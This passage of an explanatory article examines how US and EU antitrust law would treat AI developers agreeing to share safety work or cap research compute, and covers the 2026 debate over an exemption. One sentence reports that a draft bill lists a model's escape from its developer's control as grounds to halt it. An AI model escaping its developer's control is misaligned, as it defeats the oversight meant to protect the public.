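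The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives somewhat firmer protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and to bodies that write technical standards. Those that notify the government are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. With that limit, the agreement in the four-firm example would stop being profitable at a 60 percent chance of losing in court, rather than 20 percent.

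Shared safety tests would probably qualify under the Act, but a compute cap probably would not. The Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, and most agreements that restrict their research outside the venture, as a cap on capabilities research would. A standards body such as SAFA could seek the Act's protection if it had open and balanced procedures, including a right of appeal, but its member companies would not share that protection.

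Felstead proposes a narrow exception to the Act for safety pauses. Developers would have to agree on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, and only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability. A permanent cap of 15 percent on research compute would not fit the exception well. To use it, a body would need to tie its cap to particular findings and let the cap lapse once developers had dealt with them.

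He also sees merit in a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that copies an exemption Congress created in 2015 for sharing information about cyberattacks. The bill would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. That phrase could cover incident reports and perhaps some compute figures, but a promise to do less research is hard to describe as information or assistance.

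### Public supervision

In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that let growers sell only 30 percent of their standard raisins freely and required them to put the rest into pools. The Court assumed that a private agreement to do the same would have been illegal, but held that Congress meant the Sherman Act to restrict private conduct, not the acts of a state. It upheld the programme even though more than 90 percent of the raisins left California.

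However, a state cannot simply give companies permission to collude. Later cases require the state to adopt a clear policy of displacing competition and to actively supervise the result. In 2015 the Court refused to protect a North Carolina dental board on which practising dentists held most of the seats. The board had told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, and no state official had reviewed its decision.

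A body of AI developers could therefore recommend a cap under state law, but an official from outside the industry would have to examine the substance of each decision and have the power to change or reject it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which makes it a plausible place to try, but developers can train models elsewhere, and Congress could override the state's law.

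Federal officials cannot grant similar protection on their own authority. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might let them supervise an agreement, and Felstead suggests studying it further. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. A compute cap would be a much less natural use, because the Act mainly helps the government obtain more of something. It would also require a president who wanted AI development to slow down.

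Farmers have had their own exemption since 1922, and fishers since 1934. These exemptions let producers market their goods together through associations that meet certain conditions, such as giving each member one vote or limiting dividends. A federal department can step in if an association raises prices unduly. AI developers do not qualify, and a similar law might not help them much. Courts have rejected farmers' argument that the exemption for joint marketing also covers limits on production. In 2011 a federal judge in Idaho concluded that it did not cover an agreement to plant fewer potatoes. An exempt association also has no right to force outsiders to join, as the Mississippi shrimpers learned.

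Congress could pass a law permitting a cap or imposing one. Permission would protect the developers that joined but leave others free to expand. If the law set the limit, compliance would not be a conspiracy, and the law could bind Meta as well as the founders of SAFA. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Congress would also have to give officials a clear standard for setting the cap. A law that let an industry committee set it would be open to the objection that defeated the Recovery Administration's codes in the Schechter case.

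### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei's September essay acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by Holland & Knight, that coordination on pace might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The essay also asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Days later, OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it. He cited airlines as an industry whose members help each other with safety.

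Amodei and Lehane disagree less than it seems. Lehane was defending talks about safety, which are probably already lawful, while Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress. An exemption for conversations would not cover those limits. Lehane's airline example does not cover them either, because airlines can share what they learn from accidents without agreeing to fly less.

Current and former antitrust enforcers have been wary of an exemption for AI developers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His predecessor Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also saw no need for one. Kanter argued that the law does not forbid legitimate cooperation on safety. That gives companies good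 reason to think they can share threat reports, but little assurance that they can agree to slow down together.

Stanley Woodward, who now runs the antitrust division, was more open. On 17 September he said the department was considering an update to its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, and he offered to meet any developer with concerns. Nobody had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That exemption is much wider than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had described.

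The same day, Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). They set out how to structure safety talks without an exemption until Washington has better leadership. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with the same commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, told the companies to stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

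Supporters of more protection reply that uncertainty discourages even lawful cooperation. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that this worry is exaggerated and that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance or prompt review letters. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that new technology would soon make an exemption written by Congress obsolete, and pointed out that agencies can withdraw bad guidance more easily.

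The critics argue persuasively against a general exemption, which would remove a check on the companies without giving anyone else control over the cap, and would not restrain a developer that refused to join. But guidance alone cannot make a numerical cap legally safe, because it does not bind private plaintiffs. Developers that want a cap therefore have better reason to ask for a law that imposes one. Amodei seems to have moved in that direction. His September essay called regulation of every American frontier developer the most effective method of pacing, and in November he proposed a law.

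Congress had not passed such a law by late November. Several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports or tests before release, and some include ways to suspend a dangerous system, according to Tam's *United States*. Anthropic's own draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have to show a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes no compute cap or antitrust waiver in the draft.

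On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance on AI, but it concerns how companies use AI and comply with existing law. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the department stressed that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI.

### The position in Europe

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union, where all the leading ones have customers. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A cap on capabilities research could fall under several of those terms. European enforcers also do not need to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing software, that coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information can be enough. The Commission can fine a company up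 to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The EU has also been strict with competitors that agree to limit themselves. In 2008 the Court of Justice considered a plan by Ireland's main beef processors to cut their capacity by about a quarter, with those that stayed in business paying those that left. The Court held that the plan's object was to restrict competition, even though the industry had far more capacity than it needed. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

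But Article 101 has an exception that American law lacks. An agreement can be lawful if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement by makers of almost all the washing machines sold in Europe to stop producing the least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society, mainly from lower pollution, were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

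A compute cap would be harder to justify. The Commission could calculate how much electricity a better washing machine saved, but nobody can reliably estimate how much risk a year's delay would remove. Developers would also have to show that better safeguards or slower releases could not achieve the same result. They would have one advantage over the American engineers, because guidelines from 2023 allow the Commission to count benefits to society at large if the customers harmed by an agreement belong to the group that benefits. AI developers' customers would be among the people a cap protected.
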